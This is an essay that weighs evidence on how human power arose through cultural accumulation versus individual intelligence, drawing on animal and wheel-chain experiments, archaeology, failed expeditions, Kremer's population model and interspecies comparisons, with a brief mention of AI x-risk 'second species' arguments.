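Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from each other something they fail to invent. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box containing peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer shut. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill over the next three months.

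Alice Bridges and colleagues used a smaller box in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one to reach sugar water. Colonies without a trained bee never opened the box in up to 24 days. When the researchers paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones, five learned both steps, although the first step brought no reward.

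If social learning of this kind occurs in bumblebees, it does not require anything like human intelligence, and it does not by itself produce human power. In both experiments, however, people invented the skill and trained the first animal to perform it. Neither experiment tested whether the learners would improve the skill and pass on the better version, as humans have done many times with technology.

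*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) mentions evidence for a form of cumulative culture in pigeons. But *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) describes the animal cases as still controversial, since they typically lack a sustained increase in complexity. Some researchers, including Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2025), now argue that human culture is special because it is open-ended. On this view, people keep finding new kinds of things to make, while other animals may refine a few habits.

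### A wheel that improved faster than anyone's understanding

Experiments with adults can test more directly whether a device can improve without anyone understanding it better. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published one such experiment in 2019. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) call it the Lille experiment in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions. Its speed depended on two things: how close the weights were to the hub, since closer weights let the wheel spin up more easily, and where its centre of mass began, since a high position on the downhill side gave it a better start.

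The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for those of the next person in the chain. Afterwards they judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The final wheels of the first students in the chains averaged 124 metres an hour, and those of the fifth students averaged 146. The maximum was about 154, so this gain was roughly 70% of the improvement still possible after the first students. Scores on the test barely changed from about 4.5 out of 10.

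In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at a similar rate. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, only six covered both the spread of the weights and the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They then understood that factor better and the other one worse.

The experiment clearly shows progress without growing understanding, but the students still had some understanding. The first students had no predecessors, yet after five attempts their wheels averaged 80% of the maximum speed. They also avoided many bad designs from the start. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, similarly argued that imperfect causal understanding is still understanding and that learners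 "do not tinker at random".

### The reply from technical reasoning

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test of understanding was flawed. For each pair of wheels, it offered a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost marks. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel, as Osiurak describes in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*.

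This time understanding rose along with speed. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) attributed this to technical reasoning, by which they mean the ability to reason about objects' physical properties and transfer what one learns to new situations. They reported a similar result in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, where participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. Copying alone would not be enough to reconstruct a good design from such information.

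The Lyon results weaken the claim that understanding stays flat while technology improves, but they do not establish that understanding caused the improvement. Someone who inherits a fast wheel has a better example to learn from, so good wheels could produce understanding rather than result from it. The "no difference" option is unlikely to fully explain the conflict, since it would have lowered scores in every generation and could have hidden only a fairly small rise.

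Högberg and colleagues ran the experiment a third time, in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. They kept the ten Lille questions but removed the disputed option. Test scores rose slightly over the generations, but people with higher scores did not build faster wheels. The researchers also graded the written theories from zero to four. These grades rose over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that comparing two pictures of wheels is a poor test of what people learn by adjusting one. If so, the dispute between Lille and Lyon depends heavily on how researchers measure understanding.

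Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, avoided that problem by changing what there was to understand. They recruited 900 people for two online experiments, again in chains of five, and divided them among three versions of the task:

1. In the first, people adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
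2. In the second, people moved four sliders without knowing that they represented a wheel. Each setting earned exactly what it would have earned as a wheel, so people could still discover patterns.
3. In the third, the computer had shuffled the rewards among the 20,736 possible settings. A setting always paid the same amount, but its neighbours gave no clue to its value.

Rewards increased over the generations in all three versions. In the third version there was nothing to understand, so people could improve only by keeping settings that happened to produce high rewards. This result is the best evidence so far that copying and selection can improve a design without causal reasoning.

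Reasoning still helped a great deal. In the first experiment, people using sliders earned about 11 pence more per attempt when there were patterns to find. Much of that was luck, because many began by placing all the sliders at equal distances, which suited the wheel. In the second experiment, which removed this advantage, patterns were worth about 4 pence, roughly as much as four generations of copying added in the shuffled version. The benefit appeared mainly in the first three generations, because later participants were closer to the best settings, where a rough idea of what works was no longer enough to choose the right small change.

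People who watched the wheel did no better than people who saw only sliders. This result counts against Osiurak's view that reasoning specifically about physical objects drives progress. It fits the general intelligence explanation rather well, because a general ability to notice patterns was enough.

Evidence from outside these chains also suggests that copying and reasoning work together. Hadza bow-makers interviewed in Tanzania had only a limited grasp of how the parts of a bow affect its performance, and *Cultural evolution*, a commentary on that research, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve "without complete causal understanding". In a 2025 brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools*, brain regions used for technical reasoning were active while people watched someone else make a tool, so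 watching an expert may involve a good deal of thinking.

The wheel task also starts everyone with a working wheel, whereas some people in a basket experiment had to make their first basket without an example. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes their success partly to being able to predict what a design would do. Small accidental improvements are easier to explain without reasoning than a first basket made without an example.

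### Larger groups and more teachers

Henrich's model predicts that skills should last better when more people can learn from each other. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Derex and colleagues tested this with a computer game. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved existing designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

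*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, reports two experiments that varied the number of teachers. In the first, people learned from either one or five members of the previous generation how to reproduce an image with editing software. Over ten laboratory generations, skill increased much more with five teachers. In the second, participants passed on a set of rock-climbing knots, and skill declined in both conditions but less with five teachers. The experiments therefore support the model on both the growth and the loss of skill.

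Other experiments have not found the effect. Some years before the paper-plane study by Fay and colleagues, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) also saw no advantage from larger groups when people made paper planes. The task was different, so these are not strict replications. One person can redesign a paper plane alone, and looking at many examples takes time away from flying one. How group members are connected may also matter as much as how many there are. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that people produced the most complex virtual objects in large groups whose members were only partly connected, and that reasoning was important in producing innovations.

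Most experiments that compare groups with lone learners give the group much more total working time. Derex and colleagues tested how much this matters with 570 American students, who combined virtual resources into tools and used them to build totem poles. Some worked in groups of two or four for 25 minutes. Others worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each. A third set worked alone in four sessions on separate days.

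Scores rose with group size and along the chains, as the collective brain theory predicts. But lone learners who returned for repeated sessions beat both the groups and the chains given the same total time. By the fourth session, they needed about 3 minutes to rebuild what they had already discovered, while the fourth person in a chain needed nearly 9 minutes to rebuild other people's discoveries. People in groups also duplicated each other's work. In a pair, 45% of the combinations a person tried were new to the group, but in a group of four only 34% were.

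These results suggest that groups achieved more mainly because they had more hours, since each hour produced less than it did for an experienced individual. In a laboratory, researchers can give one person as much time as a whole chain, but life is too short, as Kant noted, for one person to work as many hours as a hundred generations. People therefore need culture even if copying is an inefficient way to learn.

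### Short tasks and long histories

Experiments show what is possible much better than they show how often it happened. The shuffled sliders show that a design can improve when nobody can understand it, and the children working alone show that the puzzle box can be solved without teaching. But we can't learn from a laboratory wheel whether a particular kind of bow improved by accident or by careful reasoning.

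The tasks are also unusually small, and experiments with only four sliders cannot decide between the cognitive niche and the cultural niche. With ten sliders, there would be about 62 billion settings. Supporters of the cognitive niche can argue that nobody would find a good setting by luck, so people must have reasoned about where to look. Supporters of the cultural niche can answer that nobody could reason about ten interacting parts at once, so people must have kept small improvements that they did not understand.

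A wheel also has a best setting, which limits how far it can improve. Human technology keeps changing because people find new uses for old inventions and combine tools from different fields. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that their task allowed neither. People may need more reasoning to decide that a wheel would be useful on a cart than to make an existing wheel roll faster.

Högberg and colleagues point out that the participants had learned basic physics at school and adjusted the weights through a computer without touching the wheel. A hunter who makes a bow, by contrast, has handled wood since childhood and will go hungry if the bow breaks. The participants' sense of the future was also artificial. In Gothenburg, the fifth person in each chain knew that nobody would read their theory, and the quality of the theories fell.

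The biggest difference between these experiments and real life may be the feedback. In nearly every task, adults got a score within seconds, so they could keep the better design without knowing why it was better. A farmer who tries a new way of resting a field may wait years for a result, and a wet summer can hide it. When results are this slow and unreliable, people may need to reason about causes just to recognise which practice is worth copying.

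## The archaeological and historical record

Farming took thousands of years to develop, and nobody wrote down how it happened, so archaeologists have to work from bones, stone tools, charcoal and pollen. These remains can show when bodies and techniques changed and roughly how much land people affected, but they are weaker evidence of what people understood. Recent centuries also left written accounts, some of which describe capable people who died in places where others had lived for generations.

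### Hands, tools and brains

The main steps happened in roughly this order. The oldest dates are the least certain, and discoveries of earlier sites often push them back.

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 to 4 million | Human ancestors begin to walk upright |
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya |
| 2 million | Brains begin to grow well beyond the size of an ape's |
| 1 million to 400,000 | Signs of controlled fire, at first from a few scattered sites |
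| 300,000 | Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* |
| 50,000 to 10,000 | Many large animals die out, especially outside Africa |
| 12,000 | Farming begins |
| 250 | Coal-powered industry begins |

Lucy, a skeleton about 3.2 million years old from Ethiopia, belonged to a species that walked upright with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Stone tools also came before the main growth of the brain. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the dates of known sites to estimate that hominins first flaked stone deliberately about 3.9 million years ago, earlier than any of those sites. If that is right, our ancestors made stone tools for well over a million years with brains close in size to an ape's.

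This order supports Anaxagoras and Engels against the view that large brains came first. But if upright walking began six million years ago, hands were free for at least two million years before the earliest known stone tools. Hands close to the modern form existed more than a million years ago, so they cannot explain the later growth in human power. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, and a brain can change its organisation without growing.

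*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in time between early African sites long enough to suggest that people ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. One explanation is that each generation learned it from the last. Another is that the tools were so simple that people kept reinventing them.

### Tools too complex for one inventor

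Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when toolmaking became too complex for one person to invent alone. They counted the steps needed to make each kind of stone tool. They compared these counts with those for other primates' tools and for experiments in which inexperienced people chipped stone or flakes came off at random.

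*ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) reports that toolmaking took one to six steps until 1.8 million years ago, which was within the range of the comparisons. From then until 600,000 years ago it took four to seven steps, and seven is slightly above that range. After 600,000 years ago it took five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by then at the latest, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

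Other evidence fits this date. Toolmakers had begun to fix stone blades to handles, which can require an adhesive. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, experiments suggest that people would find it difficult or impossible to learn to make many of the period's tools alone or just by watching. Hearths became common, and people built wooden structures from shaped logs.

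The comparison with beginners is the weak point, because a student who chips stone for an afternoon may achieve much less than a gifted toolmaker who does it for twenty years and needs the tools to get food. Dependence on culture may also have begun more than 600,000 years ago, since most things people made from wood, hide and fibre have rotted away.

The date is consistent with both the cognitive niche and the cultural niche. Brains were growing during this period, so either theory could explain the longer toolmaking sequences, as could the cultural brain hypothesis.

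### Neanderthals at Neumark-Nord

People can make complex tools without having much effect on the land. The earliest good evidence of a substantial effect comes from Neumark-Nord, a former coal mine in Germany with the remains of two ancient lakes. Roebroeks, MacDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Landscape modification by Last Interglacial Neanderthals*, report that Neanderthals lived there about 125,000 years ago, during a warm period between ice ages. One area of less than 500 square metres contained about 20,000 pieces of worked flint and more than 118,000 animal remains.

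Pollen shows that the land around the lakes at Neumark-Nord stayed partly open for about 2,000 years, with grass and herbs among the trees. At two other lakes, 32 and 55 kilometres away, the forest was closed. Those lakes had the same climate and soil, similar shores and access to the same grazing animals, but Neanderthals left only 38 stone artefacts there. The forest at Neumark-Nord also closed in the next period, from which there are few signs of Neanderthals.

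Charcoal reached its highest level at about the time the Neanderthals arrived, but Roebroeks and colleagues cannot determine the order of events less than about 45 years apart. A natural fire may therefore have opened the forest and attracted the Neanderthals. The evidence that they kept the forest open is stronger, because the clearing lasted so long and grazing animals did not produce one at the other lakes.

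Neanderthals could have changed the vegetation at Neumark-Nord without planning to. They trampled plants, gathered firewood and lit fires, and the new growth would have attracted game. Roebroeks and colleagues say it is impossible to establish whether Neanderthals burned the land on purpose. The site is therefore evidence that they were ecosystem engineers, but not that they controlled the environment intentionally. The affected area was also small, even though Neanderthal brains were as large as ours. The pollen reflects the vegetation within about a kilometre of the lake.

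### Extinctions and early land use

*Homo sapiens* probably had much larger effects before farming began. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Barnosky, Koch and colleagues, 2004) reports that the continents had more than 150 genera of large animals 50,000 years ago, and that at least 97 were gone by 10,000 years ago. In Australia the losses followed the arrival of people. In North America people spread while the climate was changing rapidly, so the effects of people and climate are harder to separate. Where hunters caused extinctions, they had no reason to want them, because the animals were a source of food.

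Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021), in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, mapped land use from 10,000 BC to 2017 and divided the land into three types. Wildlands have no people and no intensive use. "Cultured" areas have people, but crops, pastures and cities cover less than 20% of the land. In "intensive" areas, they cover at least 20%.

People already lived on an estimated 72.5% of the land in 10,000 BC. By 2017, 51% of the land was classed as intensive, 30% as cultured and 19% as wild. Most of the change over those 12,000 years came from people using inhabited land more heavily rather than moving into empty land. The change was gradual until the late nineteenth century, when it accelerated.

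The early figure is mainly an estimate of where people lived. Ellis and colleagues infer that people shaped this land because archaeologists have found that societies of the time burned vegetation, hunted and moved plants around. But the maps do not measure the effects of these practices, and the underlying model leaves out land use before farming. An earlier version of the model classified 82% of the land as wild in 6000 BC, four thousand years after the date of the early figure. The new version classifies less land as wild, mostly because it spreads small populations over a much wider area. Its estimate of inhabited land may still be too low, because it shows nearly half of North America as empty in 10,000 BC, which conflicts with other evidence.

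Hunter-gatherers affected much more of the planet than scientists once assumed, but light use of most of the land is very different from turning half of it into fields, pasture and cities.

### The long delay before farming

If *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years old, our species spent about 96% of its history without farming. Boyd and colleagues date people with fully modern behaviour to at least 70,000 years ago. Even counting from then, people with minds like ours went almost 60,000 years without farming. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the delay.

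One possible explanation for why art, ornaments and new kinds of tools become common about 50,000 years ago is that the brain changed in some way that skulls do not show. The archaeologist Richard Klein suggested that a mutation around then made people more inventive. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks (2000) replied in *The Revolution That Wasn't* that pigments, bone tools and long-distance exchange had appeared in Africa much earlier and at different times. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found in *The Evolution of Modern Human Brain Shape* that skulls reached their present roundness only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, though nobody knows whether this change in brain shape affected how people thought.

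A late mutation might explain the changes of 50,000 years ago, but it explains farming poorly. People independently began farming in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within several thousand years of each other. The ancestors of the first American farmers had already been separated from Eurasians for thousands of years, so the same mutation would have had to happen more than once.

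Climate explains this timing better. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that the ice age climate was too dry and changeable for farming and that low carbon dioxide made plants less productive. *Layered habitats* mentions a possible attempt to grow wild cereals at a camp by the Sea of Galilee 23,000 years ago. If people did try this, they had thought of cultivation about 11,000 years before it spread.

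A good climate was evidently not enough for people to start farming. The warm period at Neumark-Nord lasted about 11,000 years, nearly as long as the present one has so far, and *Homo sapiens* was already living in Africa, but there is no evidence that anybody farmed then.

People may at first have lacked the accumulated knowledge needed to farm. Farmers need to know a great deal about plants, and they need ways to harvest, grind and store grain. A gradual build-up of this knowledge would explain a slow start followed by faster growth, but it does not predict when farming would begin.

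Population may also have mattered, since larger and better-connected groups should keep more of what they learn. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, emphasise that hunter-gatherers move between camps and live with non-relatives, which spreads ideas through a wide network. Population is difficult to test as a cause because there are no censuses from the ice age and because better techniques also increase population.

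I think the most plausible account combines the last three explanations. Climate held farming back during the ice age, and people probably knew too little or were too few to begin it in the previous warm period. If this is right, the delay counts against the sufficiency claim unless "given time" includes waiting for a suitable climate.

### Franklin's crew

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped naval ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them near King William Island in September 1846. By April 1848, 24 of the 129 men had died, including Franklin. The other 105 left on foot, dragging boats over the ice, and none survived.

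The Netsilik Inuit had lived around King William Island for almost a thousand years. Boyd and colleagues argue that the sailors of the Franklin expedition were as good at improvising as the Inuit and had two years to do it, but lacked the local knowledge. Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and then completed the Northwest Passage.

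Park and Stenton's *Too far from shore* notes that other British crews survived with much the same equipment. On six similar expeditions between 1819 and 1855, an average of only 1.67% of the men died each year. Those crews wintered close to land, where they could hunt. Franklin's ships spent two winters at least 20 kilometres from shore, and his men had almost no fresh food for about 21 months. Park and Stenton suspect beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1, which breaks down in stored food. Recent research has ruled out lead poisoning as a main cause.

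Bad luck or a bad decision therefore put the men in a position that most expeditions avoided. But local knowledge still mattered once they were there. Ringed seals lived under the ice around the ships. The Inuit knew how to hunt them through their breathing holes, but the sailors did not.

*Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) compares Franklin's expedition with one that John Ross and his nephew James led to a nearby area in 1829. The Rosses bought fur clothing and, in one summer, 2,800 salmon from the Inuit. They also learned to trap foxes. Twenty of their 23 men survived four Arctic winters.

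The comparison is useful because both Rosses were British naval officers of Franklin's generation or the next. But their party was small, and an Inuit community of about a hundred people could not have fed 105 sailors. James also spoke the Inuit language fluently, while Franklin had no interpreter. The sailors followed a coast that had few animals and that the Inuit visited only in small hunting parties. Learning from the Inuit earlier might have saved some of the men, but probably not all of them.

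### Burke and Wills

Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1861 with John King and Charles Gray. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek about nine hours after the men waiting there left, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. They buried a message and hid the signs of their visit so well that men who returned to check did not realise they had been there.

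The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* describes how Burke rudely refused gifts of food. The explorers later tried to make the cakes themselves but did not know how to treat the plant, which contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* quotes a diary entry in which Wills wrote that, apart from the weakness, "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant". Wills and Burke died within days of each other. King found the Yandruwandha, who fed him until rescuers arrived over two months later.

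The explorers had copied only the part of the preparation they could see. They could not easily learn of the mistake from experience, because nardoo satisfied their hunger while it made them ill. The Yandruwandha had inherited a way of preparing the plant that removed some of the danger, and they ate many other foods, so they did not need to know about vitamins. Better luck at the depot would probably have saved all three men, but King's survival after they were stranded is good evidence that the creek could support a person who had the right help.

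These cases count against the view that an intelligent adult can work out how to live anywhere in a year or two. Like the example of cooks who add ash to maize, they provide less evidence about how the local knowledge began.

### Tasmania and other isolated populations

If useful knowledge depends on other people, a population that becomes small or isolated may lose it. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are the best-documented example that Boyd and colleagues give. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older, more knowledgeable people, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows, which they remembered but could not make. When migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them in about 1862, the group adopted them immediately, and its population grew.

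Researchers disagree more about Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians used only about two dozen kinds of tools, far fewer than people on the mainland used. The archaeologist Rhys Jones found that they had once made bone tools and eaten fish, but had given up both by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich's equation gives the minimum population needed to keep a difficult skill, and he argued that there were too few Tasmanians to maintain the skills they had shared with the mainland.

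Critics have proposed other reasons for each change. Harry Allen argued that seals and seabirds were a better source of fat than fish. Ian Gilligan suggested that people had used bone tools to make warm clothes during the ice age and needed them less afterwards. Some mainland tools may have appeared only after the sea rose, in which case Tasmanians never had them. Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' simple tools were adequate for the way they lived.

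These alternatives are plausible, and the Tasmanians did survive for hundreds of generations. But they may still have been worse off without the tools they lacked, because Tasmanian winters are cold and warm clothing would have been useful. The Polar Inuit are a stronger example of harmful loss because they took their lost tools back up as soon as they could. But they lost those tools when an epidemic killed the experts, which is different from the slow decline that Henrich's model describes.

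Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania*, tested the idea on ten Pacific island societies. They counted only tools for getting food from the sea, to reduce the effect of environmental differences. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations also tended to have more complicated tools.

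The relationship was far from exact. Yap had 43 kinds of tools for fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 for about 8,000. Contact with other islands may explain why Yap had so many, but the Trobriands also had a lot of contact. Ten societies are too few to separate the effect of population from the effects of other differences among the islands. Vaesen and colleagues argue more generally that the population models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. They reject population as the established explanation for Tasmania, for the slow change in early stone tools, and for the later burst of new ones in Europe.

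I find Kline and Boyd's result persuasive evidence that population can matter, since the islanders presumably did not differ much in intelligence. It does not show that population is usually the main cause.

### Kremer's separated landmasses

The economist Michael Kremer applied a similar idea to whole continents in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His basic model has three parts:

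1. Total output is *A* · *p*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and α is between 0 and 1. Because land is limited, output per person falls as the population grows.
2. People multiply until they have just enough to live on. Better technology therefore produces more people instead of richer people. Population grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate at which technology grows.
3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use. Technology therefore grows at a rate of *g* · *p*, where *g* is a constant.

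These assumptions imply that population grows at a rate of *g* · *p*/(1 − α), so a population ten times as large grows ten times as fast. Growth is very slow for a long time and then becomes fast, even if nobody's ability changes. Kremer found that world population roughly followed this pattern until the middle of the twentieth century, when richer people began to have fewer children.

He then compared landmasses that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. If they started with similar technology, the larger ones, which could hold more people, should have progressed faster. Since better technology supports a larger population in the model, the larger landmasses should also have been more densely populated by 1500.

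| Landmass | People per square kilometre in 1500 |
|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 0.36 |
| Australia | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0 |

The order of the regions by population density is close to what Kremer predicted, although the range for Tasmania overlaps the figure for Australia. People on Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out thousands of years earlier. Many historians now think the Americas had several times as many people as Kremer assumed, but even 60 million would give a density of only about 1.6 people per square kilometre.

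The main problem with Kremer's comparison is that it has only five cases, and they differed in more than size. The largest landmass also had the most domesticable plants and animals, and Australia is very dry. The comparison fits the collective brain theory, but it would look much the same if farming had depended mainly on the available species.

### Industry and conquest

Industrialisation is the clearest case of human power growing while human biology stayed nearly the same. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the historian E. A. Wrigley (2010) estimated energy use in England and Wales from the 1560s to the 1850s. Total use grew about 28-fold, and use per person about fivefold. Coal's share rose from about a tenth to more than nine tenths.

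This took only about ten or twelve generations. The economic historian Gregory Clark (2007) argued in *A Farewell to Alms* that the English had changed during the preceding centuries, because richer families had more surviving children and passed on habits such as patience, through culture or perhaps genes. Even if he is right about England, other countries industrialised too quickly for his explanation to apply generally. Japan had almost no steam engines in 1850 and was an industrial power by 1910.

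Reasoning still contributed at important steps. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 condensed steam in a cylinder so that the weight of the air pushed a piston down. Natural philosophers had discovered that air has weight in the previous century, though historians disagree about how much of their work Newcomen knew. After James Watt was given a model Newcomen engine to repair, he realised in 1765 that the engine wasted heat because each stroke cooled the cylinder, and he moved the condensation to a separate vessel. The steam engine therefore supports the individual version of the necessity claim better than the wheel experiments do, but Watt also needed Newcomen's machine, skilled metalworkers and cheap coal.

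Europeans used preindustrial and later industrial technology to conquer much of the world, and many took this as proof that they were more intelligent than other peoples. The geographer Jared Diamond argued against this view in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Of the 14 large mammals that people domesticated before the twentieth century, 13 had wild ancestors in Eurasia. Eurasia also had many suitable wild grasses, and crops could spread east and west through similar climates. Eurasia therefore had dense farming populations early, followed by cities, writing and metal weapons. Diseases also spread in these populations, which developed some resistance to them. When Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, he had steel swords and horses, and smallpox had already helped to start a civil war among the Incas.

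Bacon had attributed such differences to "the arts" and denied that soil or climate mattered. Diamond agrees about the arts but thinks soil, climate and local species explain why some peoples acquired them sooner. Critics object that he gives too little weight to politics and individual decisions, and geography on this scale explains Eurasia's advantage better than Europe's advantage over China. Diamond also didn't measure anyone's ability. He argues that the environmental differences were large enough to explain the outcome without differences in ability.

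His best example avoids most of these problems. Polynesian farmers settled New Zealand, and some of their descendants, the Moriori, moved to the Chatham Islands, where it was too cold for their crops. They returned to hunting and gathering, numbered about 2,000 and agreed to give up war. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived with guns, killed many of the Moriori and enslaved the rest. The two peoples had shared the same ancestors only a few centuries before, so a difference in intelligence is very unlikely to explain such a one-sided conquest. The Māori had kept farming and fighting, and had recently bought guns from Europeans.

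## Comparisons among species and among people

Testing the claim that power scales with intelligence requires cases in which intelligence differs, unlike the conquest of the Moriori. Animal species differ in intelligence far more than people do, but they also differ in almost everything else. Researchers can measure differences among people better, and can compare people who live in the same society.

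### Large effects from small brains

If power means the size of a species' effect on its surroundings, the scaling claim fails. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that oxygenated the atmosphere, have no nervous system. In north-eastern Brazil, termites have built about 200 million mounds across an area the size of Great Britain, using about ten cubic kilometres of soil from their tunnels. Beavers dam streams, and the ponds behind the dams fill with silt and eventually become meadow, so a few families can reshape a valley floor. The table compares the effects of these ecosystem engineers with those of animals with much larger brains. The masses are approximate.

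| Organism | Brain mass | Main effect on its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | No brain | Oxygen in the atmosphere |
| Termites | Under 0.001 g | Mounds and tunnels across whole regions |
| Beaver | 45 g | Dams, ponds and wet meadows |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | Spreads seeds, with little lasting change |
| Human | 1,350 g | Farms, cities, mines and a warmer climate |
| African elephant | 5,000 g | Fells trees and keeps savanna open |
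| Sperm whale | 8,000 g | Carries nutrients from deep water to the surface |

Brain mass is a crude measure of intelligence, partly because large animals have large brains whether or not they are clever. Dividing by body mass overcorrects, since the brain makes up about 2% of a human's body and about the same share of a mouse's. Biologists therefore usually estimate the brain size expected for an animal of a given weight and compare each species' actual brain size with it. Humans come first on this measure, but capuchin monkeys score higher than chimpanzees despite doing worse on the puzzle box that Dean and colleagues gave to both. Counting neurons doesn't solve the problem either, since the long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many as a human in its neocortex, the outer layer of the brain.

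Greater intelligence does not reliably give one species control over another either. In her list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats and do not obviously control the environment more than gnats do. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* makes the same objection with elephants and moths, and Carlsmith made it with chimpanzees and mice. These pairs are not ideal, because an elephant would gain little from ruling gnats. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an online forum, offers a better comparison. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions and would gain a lot from controlling them, but the cats still kill some chimpanzees.

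### A threshold with one species above it

Defenders of the scaling claim can reply that it concerns deliberate, open-ended control, and beavers have little of that. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that captive beavers would pile building material against a loudspeaker that played the sound of running water. Beavers are skilled builders, but they build only one kind of structure, partly in response to that sound. On this view, intelligence brings open-ended control only above some threshold, which neither elephants nor chimpanzees reach.

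The reply is reasonable, and it explains why the ranking of the other animals looks so haphazard. Below the threshold, teeth, body size and breeding rate would matter more than small differences in intelligence. But accepting it means abandoning the simplest version of the scaling claim, that every increase in intelligence brings some increase in power.

It also relies on a single species. Humans differ from chimpanzees in language, cooperation, teaching, length of childhood, skill with the hands and the use of fire, as well as in brain size. Any one or several of these could have put humans over the threshold. People commenting on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* proposed the accumulation of knowledge over generations, weapons better than other animals' natural ones, and shelter with stored food. All three fit the evidence because, among living species, they are true only of humans.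 One commenter added that elephants and killer whales also pass on learned behaviour but may have the wrong bodies to discover fire or farming. If so, a whale could be above the threshold in intelligence and still lack the power to reshape its environment.

Neanderthals are the nearest thing to a second case, but they died out before anyone farmed, and we cannot know what they would have done with another 40,000 years and a stable climate. The separate inventions of farming are more informative, because they make it unlikely that farming was a fluke of one human population. But the inventors all belonged to the same species, so comparing them cannot show which human ability mattered.

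Humans are proof that a creature with the whole human set of abilities can gain this kind of power, but one example is not enough to determine which abilities were needed, where the threshold lies, or whether power keeps rising with intelligence above it. The reasoning can also become circular, because anyone can draw a line just below the only species that succeeded. The threshold becomes testable if its defenders define it without referring to power, for example as the ability to build on inherited techniques without limit. A second species with that ability, suitable limbs and plenty of time, but no unusual control over its surroundings, would then be evidence against the threshold.

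### Brains and survival in birds and mammals

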